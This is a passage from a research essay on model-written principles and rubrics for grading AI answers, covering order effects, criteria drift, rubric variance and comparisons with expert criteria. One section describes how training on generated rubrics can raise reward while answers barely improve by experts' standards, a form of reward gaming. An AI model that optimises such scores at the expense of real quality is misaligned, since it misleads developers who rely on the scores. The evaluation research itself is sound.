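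When participants committed to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that the order can matter, because the researchers changed the order itself. The result also supports designs such as ReVeR, in which the model writes its rubric before it sees any answers. But attitudes to women in policing may have changed since 2005, so a new test would have to show that the bias still exists before testing whether committing in advance removes it.

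### Philosophers who saw the same cases in a different order

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral cases in different orders. In one case, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. In another, someone pushes a man in front of the trolley to stop it. Many people accept the first act and condemn the second. One justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm merely foreseen as a side effect.

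Philosophers who judged the switch case first were less likely to rate the two cases as equivalent (54% did) and more likely to endorse the doctrine later (62% did) than those who judged the pushing case first. Specialists in ethics were no more resistant to this order effect than other philosophers.

The order of the cases has no bearing on whether pushing someone is wrong, so it can't be a good reason to accept the doctrine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the philosophers were rationalizing their earlier judgements. The first case may also have drawn attention to a consideration that then influenced both the judgements and the principle. The philosophers' principles would still be unstable, but they wouldn't have been fitted to the judgements.

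The results also varied by principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) later explained that the order affected philosophers' endorsement of double effect and of a principle about moral luck, the idea that blame can depend on results outside a person's control. It did not have the predicted effect on their endorsement of the principle that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern. The two researchers called the evidence tentative and thought the effect depended heavily on context, which is fair given the mixed results.

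### Principles that people use but can't state

Researchers have to find out what influences a person's verdict before they can check whether the person has explained it correctly. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) wrote 18 pairs of cases, with one difference between the cases in each pair. In one pair, for example, a man who wants to stop a boxcar either pulls a lever that drops someone in front of it or pushes the person with his own hands.

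In an online test, 332 people judged pairs of scenarios, and three principles fitted their judgements: harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, intended harm is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. The difference in judgement between the two scenarios was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs. The researchers then showed people pairs in which they had judged the two scenarios differently and asked them to explain why. The table gives the percentage of the 526 explanations in each category, and some explanations belonged to more than one.

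| Principle behind the judgements | Gave a reason that fitted | Unsure how to justify | Denied any moral difference | Claimed a mistake or invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts are worse than omissions | 81 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Contact is worse than no contact | 60 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| Intended harm is worse than foreseen harm | 32 | 22 | 17 | 29 |

Most people could explain why they judged acts more harshly than omissions, but fewer than a third gave an adequate reason for treating intended harm as worse. Some assumed the victim would survive even though the case said he wouldn't, and others said they had clicked the wrong button. A few may have been right, but such claims were almost twice as common when people explained judgments about contact and intention as when they explained judgments about acts and omissions, so they can't all be ordinary errors.

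These results count against the idea that people always rationalize, since the reasons people gave for many verdicts matched a factor that was shown to affect them. But Cushman and colleagues point out that people may have worked out the right reason only when asked. Their method can show that a stated principle doesn't explain someone's judgements, but when the principle fits, the method can't establish that the person consciously reasoned from it.

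The explanations for physical contact also show that a principle can be useful even when someone works it out after making a judgement. Some people identified contact as the basis of their judgement and then rejected it as a poor reason. An auditor could likewise use a model's after-the-fact principles to expose a standard that nobody would defend, but would first need to use pairs of prompts like these to check that the principle describes what actually affects the verdict.

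### Learning the criteria by grading

Research on how people grade a model's outputs supports letting them see answers first. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and a person marks outputs as good or bad. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

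Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant, who had not considered whether "Nike" was an acceptable answer when the tweet said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues called these changes "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also learn what their criteria are by grading. This use of "drift" differs from the one defined earlier because the person may have a good reason for the change.

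The hashtag question looks like learning, since the output exposed an ambiguity in the original criterion. Another change is harder to classify. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities. They may have realised the rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered the standard to suit what the model could do. It would help to know whether they would have relaxed the rule after seeing outputs from a model that always followed it.

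The participants could go back and change earlier grades, and some did. Regrading is a useful safeguard because it applies a revised criterion to cases other than the one that prompted the revision. But trying to stay consistent can also preserve a mistake. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The study by Shankar and colleagues makes it doubtful that a person can write a complete list of criteria from the prompt alone, even for a fairly simple job. They also make the stronger claim that it is impossible to settle criteria completely before judging outputs, but a study of nine people working on one task can't establish that in general.

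### Criteria from experts, lay users and models

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing models' answers. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help with diet or mathematics. Each person read three prompts in one of the two fields and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers to each prompt and added or revised criteria. Five language models did the same.

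The dietitians set precise requirements before they saw any answers. One required that any recommended cereal have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre. The models mostly restated the prompt in general terms.

After seeing the answers, both experts and lay users added criteria for what was missing or wrong. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling when an answer recommended them. The models did not respond to errors this way, and tended to turn whatever an answer contained into a requirement. One model added a requirement to identify the cereal's high sugar content as a problem only after an answer had done so. The models' criteria sometimes contradicted the experts'. After reading the same answers, a model added a requirement to explain the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

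The experts were influenced by the answers too. Before seeing any answers, the nutrition experts wrote no criteria about how easy an answer was to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. They also began to ask for features that an answer had just displayed, such as stating at the start whether a food was a good choice. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real drift and how much is overfitting, where the criteria fit these particular answers too closely. The study can't settle this, because nobody wrote a second list without seeing any answers, and some of the additions may have come from thinking about the prompt for longer. CriticGen's answer-specific rubrics raise a similar question about models.

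Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria first and review them after seeing outputs, and that models write theirs only before seeing outputs. The advice for experts is sensible, though nobody has tested the full procedure or checked whether the resulting criteria lead to better grades. The advice for models conflicts with the checklist experiments described earlier, in which a model wrote better lists after reading answers. That model had instructions to list all the ways an answer might fail, whereas Szymanski and colleagues gave their models minimal instructions. Their models also date from 2024, so the difference between people and models may be smaller now.

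### Telling learning from rationalization

Whether a revision is learning depends on what prompted it and where the person is willing to apply it. The dietitian who ruled out carb cycling had noticed advice she considered harmful, and she could apply the new criterion to any other answer that gave it. The participants who adopted a different principle for Tyrone than others did for Chip were responding to a feature that nearly all of them called irrelevant. The proper-noun rule is harder to classify because nobody knows what prompted the change.

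Researchers could test such revisions by showing two groups the same outputs, labelled with different companies' names, and letting both groups revise their criteria. If one group relaxed a rule only when a favoured company's output broke it, that would be evidence of rationalization. Neither study of criteria drift made this comparison, so their results show that criteria change but not how much of the change comes from learning.

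Writing the criteria first prevents people from tailoring them to a particular answer or applicant, but it also prevents them from using what they would have learned from the answers. The checklist experiments avoided part of this trade-off by grading fresh answers, but that doesn't help when the bias comes from the prompt. A person who reads that the victim is called Tyrone Payton can still fit a principle to that fact before seeing anyone's answer, and a model might do the same.

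The comparison between people and models is only suggestive. Uhlmann and colleagues explain their results by political loyalty and a dislike of prejudice, and there is no reason to assume that a model's leanings have similar causes. A model may have learned patterns of justification from human writing, but that would have to be tested on the model. People also remember their earlier answers, whereas developers decide whether a model sees its own. A model shown the principles it had written for similar prompts might become as consistent as the students in Study 2. It might also keep applying whichever principle it wrote first, so developers would need to repeat the test with the prompts in a different order.

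## How much principles vary across repeated and similar prompts

A model that writes new principles for each prompt may write different ones when it gets exactly the same prompt twice, because it chooses its words partly at random. It may also write different principles when someone rewords the prompt without changing the request, or incompatible principles for two similar prompts, as in the example of the employer and the union. An experimenter has to measure how much the principles vary across identical prompts first, because some conflicts arise by chance.

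Suppose the model writes the privacy principle in a share p of its runs on the employer's prompt and in a share q of its runs on the union's, and writes the confidentiality principle the rest of the time. An experimenter who takes one principle from each prompt will find a conflict with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs on the same prompt also conflict sometimes. Averaged over the two prompts, the probability is

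p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

Subtracting the conflict rate within prompts from the rate between prompts leaves (p − q)², which is zero unless the prompts make a difference. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the principles conflict 74% of the time between prompts and 25% within them, so the prompts account for 49 percentage points. If p and q are both 0.6, the principles conflict 48% of the time both between prompts and when the same prompt is repeated, so the prompts account for none of the conflict. The same subtraction works for rewording.

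### Three rubrics for the same task

The most detailed measurement of variation across repeated prompts comes from software engineering. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent read a software project and a description of a problem in it, then write about ten yes-or-no criteria for a good repair, weighted from 1 to 3. A second model then used the criteria to grade repairs, called patches, that the agent had not seen. Each patch's score was the weighted share of criteria it met, from 0 to 1.

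For each of 100 tasks, the agent wrote three rubrics independently, and the judge scored four patches five times under each rubric. The team measured the judge's own variation as the standard deviation of a patch's five scores under one rubric. They measured variation between rubrics by averaging each set of five scores and taking the standard deviation of a patch's three averages. The mean standard deviation was 0.0200 for repeated scoring and 0.0814 across rubrics, about four times as large. Averaging five scores reduces the judge's variation to about 0.009 (0.0200 divided by the square root of 5), so nearly all of the 0.0814 comes from changes in the criteria.

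| | Same rubric, marked again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.960 | 0.732–0.750 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 of 100 | 33–37 of 100 |

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ignoring ties, 0.96 means that about 98% of pairs of patches keep their order, and 0.74 means that about 87% do. The last row understates the difference, because a task counted in the first column only if all five markings agreed, while the second column compares only two rubrics at a time.

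This variation did not show in the number of criteria or how they were weighted. The rubrics averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria, and the share of weight on each of four kinds of criteria differed by at most half a percentage point. The repeat control for CriticGen could also miss such variation, because it compared only the words in the names of the criteria.

Rubrics can score individual patches differently even when their average accuracy is similar. Gerek and colleagues calculated how often a rubric scored a patch that passed the project's tests above one that failed them. The three sets of rubrics gave 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818, where guessing would give 0.5. But across 1,451 patches, a new rubric changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, which is a third of the 0.32 gap between the average passing patch and the average failing patch in the full collection. These changes would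 matter to a developer who used the scores to train a model, because the training would reward individual answers.

Gerek and colleagues treat each rubric as a sample from a larger set of requirements, which explains how two rubrics can reverse a ranking without contradicting each other. One list might require that a repair leave other features alone, and another that it handle unusual dates. Both requirements are reasonable, but a patch that meets only one of them wins under one list and loses under the other. Because the lists contain no contradictory sentences, an auditor has to apply both to the same answers to find the conflict.

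These figures come from one model that wrote rubrics, mostly for small repairs to Python programs. Advising a grieving person probably leaves more room for choice than fixing a bug, so the principles written for it might vary more, but that would need to be measured separately.

### Applying the same principles again

Even when the principles stay fixed, a judge doesn't always apply them the same way. With narrow criteria about code, the variation is small. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, 2026) had GPT-5 mark 200 criteria five times each. The verdict changed at least once for 2 of the 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for 9 of the 100 written by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. They attribute this consistency to their instruction that every criterion cover a single point and make sense on its own. In the study by Gerek and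 colleagues, 4.8% of verdicts on single criteria varied over five markings.

Broader principles are less stable. Clifford and colleagues took 60 principles that six models had inferred from human preferences, and asked each model whether a principle applied to a pair of answers and, if so, which answer it favoured. When the same model answered twice and found the principle relevant both times, it chose the same answer 80.5% of the time. Two different models chose the same answer 72.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper's summary gives 73%, the figure its tables list for an improved set of principles.)

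Across repeated runs, a single model disagreed with itself in 19.5% of cases, while different models disagreed in 27.8%, so only about 30% of the disagreement between models goes beyond what repetition produces. This suggests a more modest reading than that of Clifford and colleagues, who conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how models read the principles. Much of that 30% involves the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano. The other five models agreed with one another 75% of the time on average, and DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a model agreed with itself (80.5%). However, stronger models may agree with themselves more often than average, in which case their baseline should be higher.

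As mentioned earlier, a model's overall verdict agreed with a majority vote among the principles 73% of the time. Nobody reports how often the model would repeat its own verdict, so some of the 27% disagreement may be chance. A cleaner comparison in the same paper is between the majority vote and a rule that follows whichever applicable principle has the best record. Both rules use the same recorded verdicts, so chance can't explain why they disagreed on 16.6% of cases. They disagreed because the list doesn't specify which principle should win.

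The team also tried rewriting weak principles after showing a model examples where they had worked and failed. Many of the new versions contained exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". These exceptions settle some cases but also give models another phrase to interpret differently. Agreement between the model's overall verdict and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. But agreement between models on which answer a principle favoured barely changed, and agreement on whether a principle applied at all fell slightly, from 82.8% to 80.9%.

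These principles all came from fixed lists, so the 80.5% measures only how consistently a model applies a principle it is given. When a model writes its own principles for each prompt, differences in what it writes add further variation.

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested a method called GER-Eval, in which a model designs its own criteria for judging text and then applies them. It reports that models apply their own criteria reliably, though less so on factual tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that the criteria differ from one model to another. If so, a developer who replaces the model that writes the principles also changes the standard, even if the instructions stay the same. Reliable scoring also doesn't show that a model would write the same criteria a second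 time. The judge in the coding study was very reliable with a fixed rubric, and most of the variation appeared only when the agent wrote a new one.

### Rewording the question

A judge that gives consistent scores to the same answer may still score similar answers differently. One coding task asked for a new default setting, and four systems submitted patches that made the same effective change and nothing else. Under the same rubric, three patches scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. The judge marked each patch only once, so the gap may have come from an unlucky run, but scores typically varied by only 0.02 between runs.

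*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons on moral questions. It cites Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE), a measure researchers used in 2024 to show that leading models gave divergent answers to moral questions with the same meaning. Because divergent answers can differ in emphasis and still recommend the same thing, Nokhiz and colleagues looked for logical contradictions.

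The team wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child says he is at the shop. For each scenario, the team wrote three prompts reflecting each of three moral theories: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on well-being; and virtue ethics, which judges the character of the person acting. Three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answered each prompt once. Gemini agents and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, a notation with symbols for what is possible, necessary, obligatory or permitted, and the team compared the three answers in each group pair by pair.

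The 78% figure comes from 7 of 9 pairs, all from the dementia scenario under deontology. Adding up the cells in the paper's tables gives 19 contradictory pairs out of 108, or about 18%. Of the 36 pairs for each theory, 9 were contradictory for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics.

The prompts probably inflate even the lower figure, because they differ in more than wording. According to one deontological prompt, lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. According to another, telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both include the question "Is this morally correct?", but "this" means lying in the first and telling the truth in the second, so a perfectly consistent person might answer no to one and yes to the other. In one utilitarian prompt about a library budget, funding small rural branches would bring great benefits,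 and in another, an even split would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should answer differently if those facts differ.

The translation into logic also adds contradictions. Llama's two printed answers about the mother are much the same: both say that a comforting lie can be justified and that the choice depends on weighing several considerations. One translation makes the moral correctness of the choice depend on motives and consequences, while the other makes it depend on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two conditions "do not completely align", but both statements could be true. In the library example, Llama called it "morally justifiable" to fund the smaller branches. The translation turned this into an obligation, which put it in conflict with a second answer that said favouring busy branches might also be justifiable.

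Llama's score for the dementia scenario confirms that the method counts other differences as contradictions, as well as opposite verdicts. All three pairs of Llama's answers were marked as contradictory, but at least two of any three answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same.

The study also collected only one answer to each prompt, so it has no baseline for how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. It therefore gives little idea of how often wording alone makes a model reverse its moral judgement. It does point to a danger for per-prompt principles, because the model that writes them also reads the user's framing. The model may write a principle about honesty if the user calls a lie a breach of duty, but one about kindness if the user calls the same lie an act of protection. An experimenter could test this by varying the description while keeping the facts, the act and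 the question the same, and running each version many times.

### The missing experiment on similar prompts

A limited search found no study that has a model write principles for pairs of similar prompts and then swaps the principles between the prompts. The closest is *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which measured how much the wording of criteria overlapped across 200 medical cases, using about 2,400 criteria from each of several rubric writers. When a model wrote criteria without retrieved reference material, it often repeated itself word for word, such as by requiring clear and concise language in many unrelated cases. Retrieved material made near-duplicates 16 times less likely.

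*InfiMed-ORBIT* treats repetition as a fault because its goal is criteria that suit each patient. The same repetition could reassure someone worried about incompatible principles. But overlap in wording doesn't show whether criteria are compatible, since two criteria can contradict each other while differing only by a "not", and two that share no words can be compatible.

A direct test would use pairs of prompts that differ in one feature that a separate group of people has judged irrelevant, such as who is asking. It should also include pairs with a relevant difference, such as one organization's members having agreed to searches, to check that the method doesn't penalise justified variation. The model would write principles perhaps 20 times for each prompt and 20 times for a reworded version, with no memory of earlier runs. The experimenters would prepare the same two candidate answers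 for every prompt, such as helping with the request and advising against it.

People would then decide which answer each principle favours on its own prompt and on the other prompt in the pair. A model could do this more cheaply, but the experimenters would first have to check that its verdict changes when the principle changes. The judge tested by Bagaria and colleagues usually kept the same verdict. Finally, the experimenters would calculate how often principles conflict between runs, between wordings and between similar prompts, and subtract the rate between runs from the other two.

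With twenty runs of one prompt, the estimated share of privacy principles could be off by up to about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment would need many pairs of prompts. It would also have to use the same instructions and settings as the training pipeline, because a model that picks its words less randomly will vary less between runs.

### What averaging can remove

A developer could generate several sets of principles for each prompt and average the scores. If the sets vary independently, the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of sets. In the coding study, averaging over three rubrics would reduce the standard deviation from 0.0814 to about 0.047, and averaging over about 17 would reduce it to 0.020, the judge's own standard deviation. Gerek and colleagues did not test this, but they compared rubrics of different lengths on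 44 tasks. Rubrics with about 23 criteria separated good patches from bad ones about as well as rubrics with about 10 (0.754 against 0.751). One longer list may therefore be a poor substitute for several separate ones, though the comparison was small and didn't measure how much the longer lists varied.

Averaging reduces chance variation, but principles can also be incompatible because the model consistently treats two prompts differently. The table shows how often the employer and the union would get opposite treatment if the developer generated several principles for each asker and followed the majority.

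| Share of runs with the privacy principle | One run | Majority of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Employer 60%, union 60% | 48% | 43% |
| Employer 90%, union 20% | 74% | 93% |

In the first row, the conflict is due only to chance and falls slowly, to 26% with 25 runs. With enough runs, both askers always get the privacy principle. In the second row, the majority vote makes the unequal treatment almost certain. The scores would become more repeatable, so a developer who checked only repeatability would think the problem had been solved.

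Using several models to write the principles might cancel a bias that only one of them has, but not one they share. Pooling the principles written for the employer and the union, and applying the pooled set to both, would remove the conflict between the two sets. But the principles would then work like a small constitution instead of belonging to a single prompt, and someone would have to decide which requests are similar enough to share it.

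## How generated principles compare with human-written ones

A model could write the same principles on every run and still leave out what matters most. Researchers can look for such gaps by comparing the model's principles with criteria that people write for the same prompts. In a small comparison by Zhan and colleagues, SPRI's principles scored lower on alignment than those written by psychologists. Later, larger studies give more detail on where the two kinds of criteria differ.

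### The same judge with two sets of criteria

*RubricBench* tests how often a judge model picks the better of two answers with its own criteria and with human-written ones. Its 1,147 pairs of answers come from existing collections of human preferences on chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. The researchers kept only pairs with at least one of three features that make judging hard: the request had several requirements, some of them unstated; the rejected answer looked better than the preferred one, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident; or judge models made two or more distinct reasoning errors on the pair.

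Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most merged lists had four to six criteria. The models also wrote their criteria from the request alone. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No criteria (%) | Its own criteria (%) | Own minus none (points) | Human criteria (%) | Human minus own (points) |
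|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 3.1 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 2.4 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 1.6 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 4.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 3.1 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 6.5 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 19.0 | 84.9 | 27.1 |

The gap averages about 26 percentage points. *RubricBench* sometimes writes it as a percentage, which understates it, because DeepSeek's rise from 57.8 to 84.9 is a relative increase of 47%. DeepSeek's 19-point gain from its own criteria was unusually large, as the other six judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points. The gap was nearly as large for the strongest models of the time. When *Support Vector Rubrics* tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the same pairs, it gained nothing from its own criteria, scoring 61.1%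 without them and 60.3% with them.

These figures don't estimate the gap on ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose pairs that mislead judges, which explains how two judges could do worse than guessing. But self-written criteria also did poorly in a broader test in *Support Vector Rubrics*. Across three general collections of comparisons, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without criteria and 78.5% with its own.

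The human criteria were also checked more thoroughly than the models' were, including a search for contradictions and spot checks against other answers. Part of the gap may come from this review rather than from human authorship. But when Gemini-3-Flash revised its own criteria over successive rounds, its accuracy stayed at about 58%, while two human criteria picked at random from each list raised it to 75.4%. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini either, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Averaging over many rubrics can remove chance variation, but it can't add a requirement that the model always omits.

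People also judged 100 of the pairs. They agreed with the recorded preference 92% of the time with the human criteria and 61% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. The gap evidently comes mostly from the criteria, not from the judges' ability to apply them. Knowing how the same people did with no criteria would show whether Gemini's criteria made their judgments worse or merely failed to help.

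However, judges sometimes disregarded good criteria. One human-written criterion required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge correctly noted that answer B didn't provide one, but still chose B for its better explanation.

### What models leave out and what they add

One user asked for Java code that would translate database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases". The human-written criteria required the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and to say which cases it covers. The model's criteria required the code to handle all cases and to use a particular software library that the user had not mentioned. Under the model's criteria, code that falsely claimed to handle every case ranked above an honest partial solution.

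Omissions mattered most on safety, where a good answer often has to refuse. Judges were right on 25% to 39% of safety pairs when they used model-written criteria, and on 89% to 95% when they used human ones. For a request for a fetishistic description of a real singer's body, a model wrote criteria that checked for the requested details but included none about refusing. *Support Vector Rubrics* used different instructions and got about 50% on these pairs with self-written criteria, so the wording of the instructions also matters.

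*RubricBench* also matched the two sets of criteria one by one. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. The paper calls this second figure the "hallucination rate", which is misleading, partly because two criteria counted as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. The rate also depends on how many criteria the model writes. If a model writes 15 criteria and people wrote five, ten of the model's will go unmatched even when the other five cover the whole human list, unless several match the same item.

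A separate rating suggests that irrelevant criteria explain only a small part of the mismatch. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how necessary each criterion was to the request, and gave the lowest score to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. Many unmatched criteria were probably reasonable requirements that the annotators hadn't listed or had expressed differently. This is weak evidence, though, because Haiku may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the criteria.

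### Similar accuracy from different criteria

*Support Vector Rubrics* closed almost all of the accuracy gap between self-written and human-written criteria without using any human-written ones. A model used about 36,600 human preferences to propose criteria that separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and the researchers kept a shared bank of about 1,000. For each new prompt, a small trained program picks six criteria from the bank and weights them, without access to the answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, accuracy on RubricBench rose from 59.0% with self-written criteria to 82.8%, against 83.1% with human criteria. The preferences came from the HelpSteer3 dataset, which also supplied some of the test pairs. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the criteria may still reflect the tastes of the same annotators.

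The bank and the human criteria led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs. Only the bank was right on about 13% of pairs, and only the human criteria were right on about another 13%. Two judges with these accuracies would disagree on about 28% of pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, so the bank matched the accuracy of the human criteria but made largely different mistakes. For example, one user asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. A human criterion required the revised text itself, not an analysis of it. The bank's criteria favoured clear bullet points, and the judge using them preferred a list of suggestions to the finished text.

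The bank's accuracy also depends heavily on its weights. When the researchers kept the same six criteria for each prompt but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. An auditor who compared only the wording of the criteria with a human list would miss most of the reason they worked. The bank is also a fixed list, like the 16 principles that Sun and colleagues let a model choose from, so its results are little evidence about criteria that a model writes for each prompt.

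### Showing the model criteria from similar prompts

Showing a model the criteria that experts wrote for similar prompts can also bring its own criteria closer to theirs. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B on medical prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and on research tasks from ResearchRubrics. They had a small model rate how similar each generated criterion was to each expert one, then combined the best matches in both directions into a score from 0 to 1.

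| Expert examples shown to the model | HealthBench | HealthBench, hard prompts | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.514 |
| From random prompts | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| From similar prompts | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.523 |
| From similar prompts, no reasoning first | 0.567 | 0.523 | 0.576 |

Retrieval brought the criteria only slightly closer to the human-written ones. The first three rows give the fairest comparison because the model reasoned before writing in all of them. There, similar examples beat random ones by about 0.01 in medicine and 0.02 in research. In medicine, giving the model any expert examples made a bigger difference than choosing similar ones, much as SPRI depended on its expert seeds. Turning off the reasoning helped about as much as retrieval in medicine and at least as much in research.

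Giving the model retrieved examples, rather than none, cut the share of expert criteria with no close counterpart among the generated criteria from 56% to 41%. The share of generated criteria with no close expert counterpart fell from 56% to 42%. The model also repeated itself more with retrieval. On physicians' own answers, the rank correlation between scores from generated and expert criteria rose from 0.43 with no examples to 0.55 with retrieval and no reasoning.

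A generated criterion can be worded much like a human-written one yet score an answer the opposite way. Each HealthBench criterion carries points, which are negative for faults. One prompt came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit. Without examples, the model wrote a criterion that deducts five points if an answer avoids suggesting home treatment without professional care, which penalises what a good answer should do. With retrieved examples, it made the same kind of mistake, deducting ten points for avoiding unsafe interventions. Comparing only the text would count both criteria as close to what a physician might write.

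A model isn't always at fault when its principles differ from a human list. In the physicians' list for this prompt, one item awards seven points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, and another deducts ten for recommending light abdominal pressure in the same situation. These items contradict each other unless the physicians had two different techniques in mind.

### Editing answers to compare two rubrics

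Two rubrics can also give similar scores to a set of existing answers and still disagree about how to improve them. A long, careful answer may score well on both and a careless one badly on both, even if the rubrics ask for quite different things. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, therefore changed the answers. They had a model edit an answer, as lightly as possible, until it passed or failed every criterion in one rubric. Then they scored the edited answer on the other rubric. For an edit meant to improve the answer, the measure is

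Q = (criteria met after the edit − criteria met before) / (criteria failed before)

where all the counts refer to the rubric that the editor did not see. For an edit meant to damage the answer, Q is the net share of previously met criteria that the answer now fails.

The study used 105 HealthBench questions, and GPT-5.6 Terra produced the answers and edits. The study compared the physicians' rubrics with rubrics that Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote.

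| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric | Length after edit (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all generated criteria | Expert: 11% of failed criteria gained with Opus 5's rubrics, no reliable gain with the other two | 146 |
| Pass all expert criteria | Generated: reliable gain with Qwen's rubrics only | 123 |
| Fail all generated criteria | Expert: 55–70% of met criteria lost | 42 |
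| Fail all expert criteria | Generated: 40–65% of met criteria lost | 62 |

Generated rubrics detected damage to an answer far better than improvement. One reason may be that the damaging edits removed 38–58% of the text (last column), and an answer that has lost half its words will fail many criteria on any sensible rubric. Edits aimed at a single criterion changed the length much less, yet the asymmetry remained. In 82–87% of cases where the editor made an answer meet a generated criterion it had failed, no expert criterion improved. When the editor made an answer fail a generated criterion it had met, no expert criterion got worse in 47–57% of cases. But even these damaging edits changed about twice as many words as the improving ones. Cutting answers by the same amount without using a rubric would show how much of the effect comes from lost text.

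The content of the criteria probably matters too. Generated criteria that the answers already met were more similar to the physicians' criteria than the generated ones that the answers failed. Physicians and models seem to agree on the basics, which a strong model already covers, and to differ on what else an answer needs.

This matters for training because reinforcement learning rewards a model for meeting criteria that it doesn't yet meet. Suppose an answer fails eight of a physician's criteria. Revising it to meet everything in Opus 5's rubric would satisfy about one of those eight on average, and revising it to meet everything in Qwen's would satisfy none. The reward would rise, but the answer would hardly improve by the physician's standard. A generated rubric could still be useful for detecting problems, such as a change to an assistant that makes its medical answers worse.

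Skalnes and colleagues did not train a model, however, and they cite earlier work in which training on generated rubrics raised scores on expert ones. A weaker model has more basic faults to correct, and generated and expert rubrics seem to agree on those faults. The asymmetry also did not appear in answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

### Rewarding a model for following its own rubric

In the studies so far, one model writes the rubric and the rubric is then applied to answers from elsewhere. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained a single model to write a rubric and then an answer to the same request. This is close to SPRI's arrangement, except that training rewards the model for making the two agree. The reward is

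R = 0.3·S(y, r*) + 0.5·S(y, r) + 0.2·F

Here y is the answer, r is the model's own rubric, r* is a reference rubric, and S is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets according to a separate grading model. F rewards correct formatting and rubrics with about ten criteria.

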